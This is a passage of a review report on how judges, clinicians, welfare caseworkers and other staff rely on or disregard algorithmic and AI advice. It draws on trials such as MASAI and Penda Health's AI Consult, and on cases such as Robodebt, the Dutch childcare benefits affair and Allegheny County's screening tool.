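For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 15 Pennsylvania judges and eight other officials about a sentencing tool that the state introduced in 2020. The judges overwhelmingly ignored the tool, and even supporters of risk assessment called it unhelpful.

The tool's limited output and judges' poor knowledge of it mattered more than distrust of algorithms. After years of public criticism, the state's sentencing commission had cut the output until judges saw only "Additional Information" for low- and high-risk defendants, or "NA" for the rest. "Additional Information" meant that the judge should consider ordering a background report, which some counties ordered routinely anyway. Judges were also poorly informed about the tool. Only 17% of the judges Pruss approached agreed to take part, and those who did probably knew more about such tools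 than most. The commission's early analysis also found no effect on sentencing.

Defence lawyers can be just as reluctant to use predictions. In *Barriers to Adopting Predictive Algorithms*, Abrams, Collopy and colleagues (2026) gave public defenders software that predicted their clients' sentences. The lawyers had expressed strong interest beforehand, and in tests the software predicted sentences better than they did. But they used it so little that the researchers couldn't measure its effect on sentencing. In interviews, lawyers said they had settled routines and doubted the software would help. Some distrusted it because it lacked facts they had, although it was still more accurate than their intuition.

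### Is there over-reliance in court?

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have had modest effects at most on bail and sentencing, and they find no sign of over-reliance. They point out that judges often override the scores, and that in Virginia the tool's influence weakened over time. This is good evidence against the fear that judges simply follow the scores.

It is weaker evidence against automation bias in general, because a judge can override a tool often and still follow it in the wrong cases, as many of the clinicians in the antidepressant experiment did. The review also reports that judges who saw the PSA followed it 70% of the time, but in the interim data the judge agreed with it just as often without seeing it. The Dane County trial comes closest to testing whether wrong scores caused judges to make errors they would otherwise have avoided, and it found no overall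 harm.

"Modest" also describes the tools' accuracy better than their effect on decisions. The review leaves out Albright's study, in which recommendations substantially changed bail decisions. Earlier non-randomised studies also suggest somewhat larger benefits. A meta-analysis of 22 such studies found lower rates of imprisonment and reoffending where courts used risk tools, but more than half had a serious risk of bias.

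Laboratory results are a little more encouraging than those from real courts. In a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen, summarised by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, people who saw a risk score predicted defendants' behaviour more accurately than people who did not, but less accurately than the algorithm alone. This is the usual pattern, known as augmentation without synergy. The scores reduced false positives for both Black and white defendants, but their effect on predictions for high-risk defendants differed by race. Participants in such experiments see a few relevant facts and only have to make a prediction, whereas a judge also has to sort through lawyers' arguments, police reports and the defendant's manner, and take responsibility for the decision.

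### Judges and language models

Far less is known about how judges use language models. Ben-Michael and colleagues gave Llama 3, an open model from 2024, the facts used to calculate the PSA and asked it to choose between cash bail and release. It was harsher than the judge and set unnecessary cash bail more often in every group they examined. Current models are much stronger, and this one saw only a dozen facts about each person. The model also decided alone, so the test doesn't show how a judge would decide with a model's help.

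Dyevre and Shahvaroughi mention that language models could use material that points systems can't, such as clinical reports, but their review covers only risk prediction and excludes tools that summarise or draft documents. Judges who habitually ignore risk scores may not ignore those tools, because a summary is harder to disregard for a judge who hasn't read the file.

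## What happens when doctors work with AI advice?

Radiologists in a large Swedish trial found more breast cancers with AI than without it. In Kenyan clinics, a language model improved clinicians' notes and treatment plans, but a trial found no clear improvement in patients' health. Researchers can get firmer answers in medicine than in the courts because hospitals can often assign AI at random and learn later whether a diagnosis was right.

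### Breast screening with fewer readings

Two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram in Sweden. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested an arrangement that needs fewer readings. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that software scored each scan for risk, and that one radiologist then read the low- and intermediate-risk scans while two read the high-risk ones. The software also supported the radiologists as they read.

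*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results for about 106,000 women randomly assigned to AI-supported screening or the usual two readers. The detection rates in the first row come from *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*.

| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
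|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but the fall in cancers found between screenings, called interval cancers, was not. The best estimate is 12% fewer interval cancers with AI, with a confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to count the AI arrangement as no worse if they could rule out a rise of 20%, and the upper limit of 18% narrowly met that test.

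About 90% of scans went to a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. That means about 110 readings for every 100 women instead of 200. This is a cut of about 45%, close to the 44.2% cut in reading workload that the trial recorded.

The benefit to the women is less certain than the gain in sensitivity. AI-supported screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000, so most of the extra cancers would not have come to light before the next screening. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm, and those would be treated unnecessarily. The trial did not measure deaths or overdiagnosis. It is somewhat reassuring that sensitivity rose for invasive cancers and not for in-situ ones, which have not spread into surrounding tissue and are more often harmless.

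Screening with AI also found more cancers in a German study of 463,094 women in ordinary screening programmes. It found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without AI, and recalled about the same share of women for further tests. The study did not assign women at random, so its estimate is less certain than MASAI's.

### Why radiologists did so badly in the laboratory

The MASAI result seems hard to reconcile with the mammography experiment in the section on bad advice, in which wrong suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues also found, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, that inexperienced radiologists were the most likely to follow a suggestion that made a scan look more suspicious than it was. In a screening programme, that mistake would mean calling healthy women back for tests.

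But the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues measured what happens when the advice is wrong, while the trial measured the overall effect of advice that was mostly right. They also made the advice wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate, and no patient's care depended on the answers.

A trial can show an overall gain even if the AI makes radiologists miss cancers they would have caught alone. In a study with an eye-tracking camera, ten British screening readers examined 60 sets of mammograms with and without AI. When the AI failed to mark a cancer, their median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%, and AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that they looked at the cancer less often and for less time. Suppose an AI misses 10 of every 100 cancers. With a drop of this size, readers would detect about three fewer of those ten. If the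 AI also raised detection of the other 90 by about four percentage points, the programme would detect slightly more cancers overall, although a few women would be worse off because of the AI.

### Weighing two opinions

Radiologists can also fail to benefit from good advice. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues asked professional radiologists to assess chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The history improved their assessments, but the AI's predictions didn't consistently improve them. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight compared with their own reading. They also treated the predictions as independent evidence when they often weren't.

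Doctors can also easily count the same evidence twice. Suppose half of a group of patients have pneumonia. A radiologist sees a shadow on one patient's X-ray and puts the probability of pneumonia at 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. The AI's estimate is also 80%. If the two estimates were based on independent evidence, the odds would multiply to 16 to 1, a probability of 94%. But if both are based on the same shadow, the AI's estimate adds no information and the probability is still 80%. A radiologist who counts the shadow twice will be too confident, and may skip a test that would have settled the diagnosis.

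Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can stop making these mistakes, it is usually best to give each case either to a radiologist or to the AI, and only rarely to a radiologist with AI help. MASAI did not test this, because the AI never decided alone. ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish trial, comes closer. Compared with two radiologists, one radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers (interval 0% to 9% more), and AI alone found 2% fewer (7% fewer to 4% more). A conference of radiologists made the final decision on scans that the AI flagged, so even "AI alone" replaced only the first readers.

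Doctors need to know how good advice is to give it the right weight, but they can't easily find out by seeing one alert at a time. Hundreds of American hospitals used a model from the software company Epic that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that when researchers checked the model against 38,455 hospital stays, it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors who ignored most of those alerts were behaving sensibly. Checking each alert more carefully could not have corrected the model's misses, because the missed cases produced no alerts.

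### Language models and test cases

Early results with language models were disappointing. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which 50 American doctors were given up to six written cases each. Half of them could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, and the confidence interval for the difference ran from 4 points worse to 8 points better. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors may have asked it poor questions or dismissed correct answers that contradicted their first idea, but the trial did not test these explanations.

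*Augmentation or erosion?* suggests that the difference from imaging comes from how much effort checking takes. A radiologist can look at a marked spot on a scan in seconds, whereas checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. This explanation is plausible but untested, and it can't be complete, because the radiologists in the trial by Spitzer and colleagues did gain from GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning.

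Family doctors have diagnosed simulated patients better with an AI assistant that listens to the consultation. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish doctors held 260 spoken consultations, with and without an assistant that suggested diagnoses, questions and examinations as the doctor talked. The doctors could submit up to three diagnoses, and the right one was among them in 74.6% of consultations with AI and 62.3% without. Their first choice was right in 57% of consultations with AI and 47.8% without, a difference that could be due to chance. Consultations with AI took about 11% longer.

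The comparison somewhat overstates how much the assistant helps, because doctors without it could not look anything up. The study was also small, the cases were deliberately hard, and the company that makes the assistant employs at least one of the researchers.

The study did measure over-reliance well. The assistant also ran during consultations without AI advice, hidden from the doctor, so the researchers could see how often doctors made the same mistakes on their own. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for doctors who couldn't. Without the hidden suggestions, the researchers would have attributed the full 55.8% to the AI, when at most about 17 points could be due to it, and that difference was not statistically significant.

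### When researchers plant the errors

In two trials, researchers gave doctors deliberately wrong advice from a language model. In the first, described in the section on bad advice, the errors lowered doctors' scores even though all the doctors had completed AI training. The trial included no untrained doctors, so it can't show whether the training helped.

The second trial, reported in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), tested a remedy. 72 AI-trained doctors worked through six cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. Half the doctors also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark, along with a traffic light and an accuracy rating for each recommendation. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (interval 1.4 to 13.9).

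The researchers call this a nudge, but it also gave doctors new information. Three language models from different families had produced the ratings, so a red light amounted to a second opinion from other AIs. The approach will work less well if those AIs tend to make the same mistakes as ChatGPT, and they may spot planted errors more easily than ChatGPT's own mistakes. The trial also had no group without AI, so it can't show whether doctors with the traffic light did better than they would have alone.

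Doctors may be no more easily misled by AI than by colleagues. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether they believed it came from an AI or a human expert.

### A safety net in Kenyan clinics

The best evidence from real patients comes from Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship, see most of its patients. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the officers' notes during the visit, but the officers still make every decision. Whenever an officer finishes a section, such as the symptoms or the diagnosis, the model returns a colour. Green means no concerns, yellow offers advice that the officer can open or ignore, and red opens a warning that the officer has to acknowledge before going on.

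In Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), one officer, Vyonne Njeri, recounts thinking a four-month-old boy had a cold until the AI tool displayed a yellow box with advice to check his heart. She heard a sign of a possible heart defect, and a specialist confirmed it. Njeri finds the advice helpful about half the time and seldom wrong.

Penda first gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its officers in 15 clinics. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared almost 40,000 visits. Doctors who didn't know which officers had the tool judged that those with it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or about one fewer treatment error in every 14 visits. But the doctors saw only the notes, which the tool prompts officers to complete, and two doctors who read the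 same notes often disagreed about whether the officer had made an error. OpenAI paid for the study and helped to write it.

At first, officers largely ignored the warnings. In the first month, 35% to 40% of visits ended with a red warning unresolved, about the same as among officers whose warnings were hidden. Penda then made the software faster, coached officers and showed them how they compared with colleagues, and the share fell to 20%. The reduction in treatment errors grew from 4% in the first month to 13% afterwards. An institution that copies this method should be careful, because it rewards officers for clearing the AI's warnings even when they are wrong.

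A separate randomised trial then measured patient outcomes (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026). It enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 officers. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which includes deaths and symptoms that did not clear up.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 4,693 | 4,654 |
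| Treatment failures | 102 | 94 |
| Share | 2.2% | 2.0% |

After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, although the unadjusted failure rate was slightly higher. The adjustment matters because the mix of clinics differed between the groups. One clinic supplied 329 patients to the AI group and 24 to the comparison group, while another supplied 90 and 585. The adjusted result was still not statistically significant, and is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

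So few patients had a treatment failure that a modest benefit would have been hard to detect. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people to find a meaningful difference. The tool did improve what officers wrote. Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits were more likely to judge the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the officer had the AI tool. But the trial found no clear change in how officers prescribed malaria drugs or antibiotics for fever, or in how often they diagnosed high blood pressure or malnutrition, so the better notes may overstate how much care changed.

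The officers' main problem was under-reliance. Experts reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red warnings and rated 92% of them as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in only 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts thought the officer's response was justified in 28% of cases. In most of the others, the officer presumably failed to act fully on good advice. Nobody rewarded officers for using the tool, unlike in the earlier rollout, so the trial may understate what the tool can do with coaching.

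The model cost about four US cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, so even a small benefit could still be worth having. Neither figure includes the cost of building and running the whole system. The median visit lasted 11 minutes with or without the model.

### When the AI works alone

If doctors use good advice so poorly, hospital managers might wonder whether they need doctors' judgment at all. Microsoft's AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) has language models act as a panel of doctors with different approaches. It asks questions and orders tests in a simulated case until it settles on a diagnosis. Microsoft AI's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (2025) describes a test of the system on 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

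The system diagnosed 85% of the cases correctly, while 21 generalist doctors got 19.9% right, according to The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*. But the doctors had to work without search engines, textbooks or colleagues. They would probably have scored higher with their usual resources, so the test may exaggerate the AI's lead.

The test is good evidence that the AI can diagnose difficult cases. It does not show whether doctors would do better with the AI than without it, and in the trial by Goh and colleagues, a model that did far better than the doctors barely helped them. A simulated case also has a known answer and an already assembled record, while a real patient may leave out the important symptom or have nothing seriously wrong. Serious illness is rarer in ordinary practice, so a larger share of the system's alarms there would be false.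 A correct diagnosis also helps only if the patient then gets treatment that works, which a simulation can't measure.

*Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (epocrates, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o1 model did better than doctors on a range of diagnostic tasks that included real emergency department cases. Using real cases addresses the objection that the cases were artificial, but the model still worked alone and did not treat anyone.

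### Do doctors lose skill?

A hospital that relies on AI also needs doctors who can work when it fails or isn't available. The main evidence that doctors may get worse at working without AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the video as the doctor works. In two randomised trials, it raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma, from 40.4% to 54.8% in the first and from 20.3% to 29.1% in the second. The gain in the first trial was mostly in small adenomas.

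*Augmentation or erosion?* reports on a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced into routine use with those done in the three months after.

| Examinations without AI | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Number of examinations | 795 | 648 |
| With an adenoma found | 226 | 145 |
| Detection rate | 28.4% | 22.4% |

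The fall of 6 percentage points (interval 1.6 to 10.5) is unlikely to be due to chance, and it remained after statistical adjustment for other factors. All 19 doctors were experienced, so the result does not come from trainees who had never learned to work without AI.

The drop in adenoma detection may still have other causes, since nobody assigned the doctors or the periods at random. The patients examined without AI after its introduction may have had fewer adenomas to find, and detection may have been falling anyway or may vary with the season. The doctors may also have kept their skill but paid less attention when the AI was off, in which case they would need reminders to look carefully rather than practice to regain the skill. Three months is also too short to show whether the effect lasts.

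Even if the fall is real, a centre could still find more adenomas overall if it used AI often enough. If the detection rate falls by 6 points in examinations without AI and rises by 9 points in those with it, the centre finds more overall once it uses AI in more than 40% of examinations. If the rise is 14 points, the threshold is 30%. These calculations are rough because they combine results from different hospitals, but they suggest that the greatest risk is to patients of doctors who have grown used to AI but often have to work without it.

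*Augmentation or erosion?* searched the literature up to August 2026 and found no other study that directly measured doctors' unassisted performance after they had used AI. The closest evidence from Penda points the other way. Among officers who could see the tool's advice, the share of visits in which its first check of any section produced a red warning fell from 45% to 35% over the study, while it stayed between 45% and 50% among officers whose warnings were hidden. The officers with the tool seem to have learned to avoid common mistakes, or at least to write notes that didn't trigger warnings. But the AI was still switched on, so this doesn't show how they would have performed without it.

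The colonoscopy software marks adenomas while the doctor is still looking, whereas AI Consult comments after the officer has written something down. Checking a doctor's work afterwards may preserve skill better than doing part of it first, but no trial has compared the two. Until one does, a hospital can check whether its own doctors are keeping their skills by having them work some sessions without AI and tracking their results.

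## What happened in welfare, employment and child protection offices?

Staff in some public offices almost always accepted the computer's output, while staff in others often overruled it. Polish job-centre advisers changed the software's assessment of an unemployed person in fewer than 1 in 100 cases. Child protection staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, departed from the risk score about a third of the time, and were more likely to do so when it was wrong. Most of the evidence comes from inquiries, audits and interviews, which show how systems failed but are less useful for measuring how much difference the staff made.

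### Job seekers in Poland

In 2014, Poland's job centres began sorting unemployed people into three groups, called profiles, which determined what help they could get. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* explains that software chose the profile from 24 pieces of data. Eight of these, such as age, sex and length of unemployment, came from registration, and an adviser collected the rest in an interview. About two-thirds of people went into the second profile, which offered the most support. Around 30% went into the third, for people facing serious difficulties such as disability or addiction, and in practice job centres offered them little.

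The tool was meant to be advisory, and advisers could accept or change the profile it produced. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska) cites ministry figures showing that advisers changed the profile in 0.58% of cases, and that about half of advisers had never changed one. If only 5% of the profiles were wrong, advisers corrected at most 12% of the errors.

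Nobody knows how many profiles were wrong, but *Are the algorithms misleading?* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska, 2021) found that the tool's data were unreliable and that its designers had fitted the formula to their prior assumptions instead of to the results of their analysis.

Advisers had little time to question a profile. In 2014 each was responsible for an average of 234 unemployed people, and by that December the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds per question. Advisers had to justify any change to a profile in writing, but didn't have to explain accepting one. The software also displayed a warning that it recorded every change, and AlgorithmWatch reports that staff feared trouble with supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. The ministry's training manual presented changes partly as a way to counter cheating when a person's attitude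 didn't seem to match their answers.

The 0.58% figure understates how much advisers influenced the results, because they also chose which answers to enter. One question asked what made it hard for the person to find work and offered 22 answers, none of which was homelessness or a criminal record. For a homeless person, one adviser chose "too much competition". Some advisers made sure homeless people ended up in the third profile whatever the score. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer*, describe such workarounds as a hidden alternative to overriding the system. A ministry that looked only at its log of changes would have seen almost complete agreement and missed this influence.

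These workarounds were not necessarily good for the unemployed, who couldn't see which answers the adviser had recorded and had no right to appeal their profile. Job centres also had a financial reason to neglect people in the third profile, because centres that got more people into work received extra money, which they could pay to staff as bonuses.

The system ended because of pressure from outside the job centres. Poland's Supreme Audit Office found it ineffective and potentially discriminatory, with single mothers, disabled people and rural residents more likely to be placed in the third profile. In the government's evaluation, 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work. In 2018 the Constitutional Court ruled that parliament, not the government, should have decided what data the tool could use, and the government moved to abolish the system by December 2019.

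### Robodebt in Australia

Australia's Department of Human Services began the Robodebt scheme in 2015 to recover supposed overpayments of benefits. The scheme used rule-based automation, not machine learning. A person's entitlement depended on their income in each fortnight, but the tax office supplied yearly totals. The system divided the total by 26 and compared the result with the income the person had reported (Information Age, *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare*).

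Suppose someone earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. Their yearly income of $26,000 averages $1,000 a fortnight, so the system would calculate that they had $13,000 of unreported income while on benefits. Averaging is accurate only for people whose income hardly changes, which often isn't true of people who claim benefits for part of a year.

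Before Robodebt, the department used the same kind of data to decide which cases to investigate. Compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, asked employers for details. Under Robodebt, the system applied averaging automatically unless the recipient supplied other information that the department accepted. The aim was to reduce human involvement and preferably remove it, according to the royal commission's overview, reproduced by Self-Employed Australia. Recipients therefore had to disprove a debt that no official had checked, sometimes with payslips that were years old.

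The remaining staff had little power to correct mistakes. A welfare rights service described a client with a brain injury whose file contained a note to stop debt recovery while a tribunal reviewed her case. The automated process continued anyway, and staff could not override it.

Staff also described pressure to work quickly. In YourLifeChoices' *Robo-debt whistleblowers lift the lid on the controversial scheme*, a compliance officer employed through a contractor recalled a target of three completed reviews a day. The department denied that staff had to complete a set number. The evidence of targets is firmer at senior levels. Karen Harfield, a senior manager, testified that senior staff resisted an overhaul because the government's budget required more interventions (The New Daily, *Top staff resistant to robodebt overhaul*, 2022). Interventions that produced incorrect debts would also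 count towards such a target.

People inside and outside the department noticed the problem. According to Macdonald's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (2023), one assistant director objected in 2014 that nobody had tested the proposal with policy or legal experts. Other staff later said they felt silenced. Recipients who appealed often won, but a tribunal's ruling cancelled only the debt under appeal. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the scheme continued until 2019 despite numerous rulings against income averaging.

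About 526,000 people received debt notices under the Robodebt scheme. The royal commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The prime minister, Albanese, quoted these words in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* on the day the commission's report was released. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations. Several would help an institution discover its mistakes, including better ways for frontline staff to give feedback and a system for alerting senior officials to important tribunal decisions. The commission also recommended publishing the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions so that independent experts could examine them.

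The commission referred six people to Australia's anti-corruption body, and NACC (2026) reports that two of them engaged in serious corrupt conduct. In June 2026 a court approved $475 million in compensation, on top of about $112 million that recipients had shared in 2022, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority, which also pays childcare benefits, used a machine learning model to score applications by how likely they were to contain errors or fraud. Officials reviewed those with the highest scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that the model treated not having Dutch nationality as a sign of higher risk. The officials received no explanation of why an application had scored highly, so they had a reason to look for faults but no particular claim to check.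 The Dutch data protection authority concluded in 2020 that the tax authority's use of nationality data was unlawful and discriminatory.

The model selected families for scrutiny, but the harshest consequences came from policy. Parents could have to repay a whole year's benefit, often tens of thousands of euros, for small mistakes such as failing to prove that they had paid their full share of the childcare costs. Officials also investigated whole groups of parents because they used the same childcare agency, without needing a risk score.

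Parents could appeal, but the country's highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing rule until 2019, so appeals often left the harmful decisions in place. A parliamentary inquiry's report, *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020), criticised ministers, parliament, the tax authority and the courts. The government resigned in January 2021. A better model would have spared some families an investigation, but those it selected would still have faced the all-or-nothing rule.

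### Child protection in Allegheny County

Staff in Allegheny County answer calls about suspected child abuse and neglect, and decide whether to open an investigation. Since August 2016 they have seen a score from 1 to 20, which the Allegheny Family Screening Tool calculates from county records. The score estimates how likely the authorities are to remove the child from home within two years. Staff must open an investigation for the highest scores unless a supervisor approves an exception.

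For a time, a software fault made the tool display some wrong scores, which made it possible to test how staff responded to them. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova worked out what the scores should have been and compared them with the scores shown. Staff decisions had changed after the tool was introduced, so staff weren't ignoring it. But they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when departing from it required a supervisor's approval. Nobody had told them which scores were wrong, so they must have been relying on something other than the score.

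These were calculation errors, which are probably easier to catch than poor predictions. Call workers could look up much of the family's history themselves, and might notice that a low score didn't fit a long record of earlier reports. The study doesn't show that they could also recognise a misleading score that had been calculated correctly.

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) examined four years of decisions in a county where staff used an algorithm to help decide which children to investigate. If the county had followed the algorithm alone, the share of Black children it investigated would have been 20 percentage points higher than the share of white children. With staff deciding, the gap was 9 points. In interviews, staff said they considered the family's whole situation and allowed for what they saw as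 the algorithm's limitations.

A smaller gap doesn't by itself show that the decisions were better, and the accuracy results were mixed and depended on the measure used. The researchers also faced a version of the selective labels problem from bail research, because an investigation can lead to a child's removal, the outcome the tool predicts. The county never intended the algorithm to decide alone. A randomised trial elsewhere, by Grimon and Mills, gives some evidence that such scores can help children. Fewer children went to hospital with injuries when child protection staff could see a similar score.

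### Why staff in Allegheny caught errors

| | Information besides the output | What staff needed to do to depart from it | How people could challenge it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | A short interview | Write a justification, which the software logged | No appeal against the profile |
| Australia | Payslips, if the recipient supplied them | Often impossible | Tribunal, one debt at a time |
| Netherlands | The family's file, but no reason for the score | Find the application in order | Courts that upheld the harsh rule |
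| Allegheny | The caller's account and the family's records | Get a supervisor's approval for the highest scores | No formal appeal against a score |

The most convincing explanation is that staff always had information the tool lacked, because the Allegheny score left out what the caller had just said. Kawakami and colleagues interviewed the county's call workers for *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022) and found that workers used this information to decide how far to rely on the score. Workers also knew that the tool predicted whether a child would be removed from home within two years, while they had to judge whether the child was safe now.

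But Polish advisers had independent information too, since they sat opposite the person, though they had little time to use it. In Allegheny, staff had been deciding which calls to investigate long before the county gave them a score, and they continued to make that decision afterwards. The Polish interview, by contrast, existed largely to fill in the tool's questionnaire, so advisers finished it with a profile but no separate judgment to compare it with.

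The effort of overriding can't fully explain the difference, because Allegheny also made it harder to disagree with the highest scores than to accept them. But a supervisor who approves an override shares responsibility for it, whereas a Polish adviser recorded a personal justification that the ministry could inspect. The EDPS warns that staff may avoid overriding a system because they fear the consequences if it later proves right.

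Targets probably made matters worse in Australia and Poland, where offices gained from completing more reviews or concentrating on the people easiest to place in jobs. Allegheny workers interviewed by Kawakami and colleagues also described organisational pressures around the use of the score. The chance to appeal doesn't explain why Allegheny's staff did better, since families had no formal way to contest a score. Appeals might have stopped Robodebt years earlier, but only if the department had treated each defeat as evidence about its method.

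The cases also involved different kinds of error. A call worker can disregard one miscalculated score, but a caseworker who thinks income averaging is unlawful, or that a family shouldn't lose a year's benefit over a small mistake, disagrees with the policy and can't correct it case by case. Even Allegheny's staff might have done little to stop Robodebt. *How Context Matters*, another study of the Polish system, argues that research on oversight has focused on the mental limitations of staff and neglected policy, organisation, professional standards and technology. These conditions also keep changing. AUTO-WELF (2025), a research project on welfare automation, reports that caseworkers regularly have to adapt their work to new automated systems, often while their tasks and responsibilities are changing too.

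### Fraud flags in the United States

US federal agencies increasingly use AI to look for fraud. Gavin Ugale (2026), in *How Human Judgment Shapes AI-assisted Anti-fraud Work*, warns that examiners may rely too heavily on a risk score or focus on the kinds of fraud they already know. As the first section showed, most flags fall on honest people when fraud is rare. Ugale recommends that agencies' pilots and audits cover how examiners use a tool as well as how accurate it is.

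Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used software called MiDAS to identify fraudulent claims and impose penalties. The agency later reviewed more than 22,000 fraud findings that the software had made without human involvement, and 93% were wrong. Nearly half of the findings in which staff had played some part were also wrong, so human involvement did not guarantee a sound decision. The two groups contained different cases, so the difference in error rates may not be due to the staff.

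### Caseworker tools in Dutch registers

As part of the Dutch response to the childcare benefits affair, many public bodies now list their algorithms in public registers. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) studied one city's register, which listed 18 systems in use. One was Avola, which applies the written rules on welfare eligibility to an applicant's details. Legal experts check the rules in the software, and caseworkers use its result when they make their own decision.

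The register describes Avola's data, the laws it applies, the caseworker's role and how to complain. The researchers asked eight people, from the city, civil society groups and municipal ombudsmen, to map how the system worked in practice. They identified risks that the register alone would not have revealed, including wrongful refusals, a gradual decline in the system's performance and applicants unable to contest a mistake. A register entry can state that a caseworker has discretion, as Polish advisers had on paper. The entry would be more informative if it also gave the number of overrides, the time staff have per case and the share of appeals that succeed.

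### AI summaries in social work

Language models support decisions in a different way, by writing part of the record that later decisions depend on. Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues (2026), in *Fault Lines*, cite a survey in which 95% of UK councils were using or exploring generative AI. They also interviewed 17 people who work on AI in the public sector, several of whom said that council staff secretly paste confidential case notes into ChatGPT, against government guidance. One described a council with more than a thousand users a month. If a council doesn't know which records its staff wrote with AI, it can't check those records for errors.

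Some councils have bought tools that record a social worker's visit and draft the notes or the assessment. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, interviewed social workers about them in a study published in 2026. The social workers said the tools saved time but made serious mistakes, including falsely indicating that someone had suicidal thoughts. These are individual accounts and don't show how often such errors occur.

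A social worker who was at the visit may spot an invented statement in an AI summary. A manager who approves care based on that summary has nothing to check it against, much like the Dutch officials who received a score without reasons. Omissions and differences in tone are harder to notice, even for the social worker. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, took the case notes of 617 people from a London council, changed only the person's gender, and had language models summarise both versions. Google's Gemma used words such as "disabled" and "complex" more often for men, and tended to play down the same needs in women. Meta's Llama 3 showed no such difference.

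Those models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently. But even a careful reader would be unlikely to notice the bias, because each summary can seem reasonable on its own. A council can check for it by repeating Rickman's test on its own notes before buying a tool and whenever the supplier changes the model.

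## What happens in hiring, lending and health insurance?

Managers who often overrode a job test hired people who left sooner. In an experiment, bank and personnel staff did not stop an AI's discrimination, even though they followed its advice only a little more often than chance. Doctors at the American insurer Cigna spent an average of about a second on each claim they refused. A mistake that harms an applicant can save a private firm money, or cost it so little that nobody looks for the mistake.

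### Managers who overrule a hiring test

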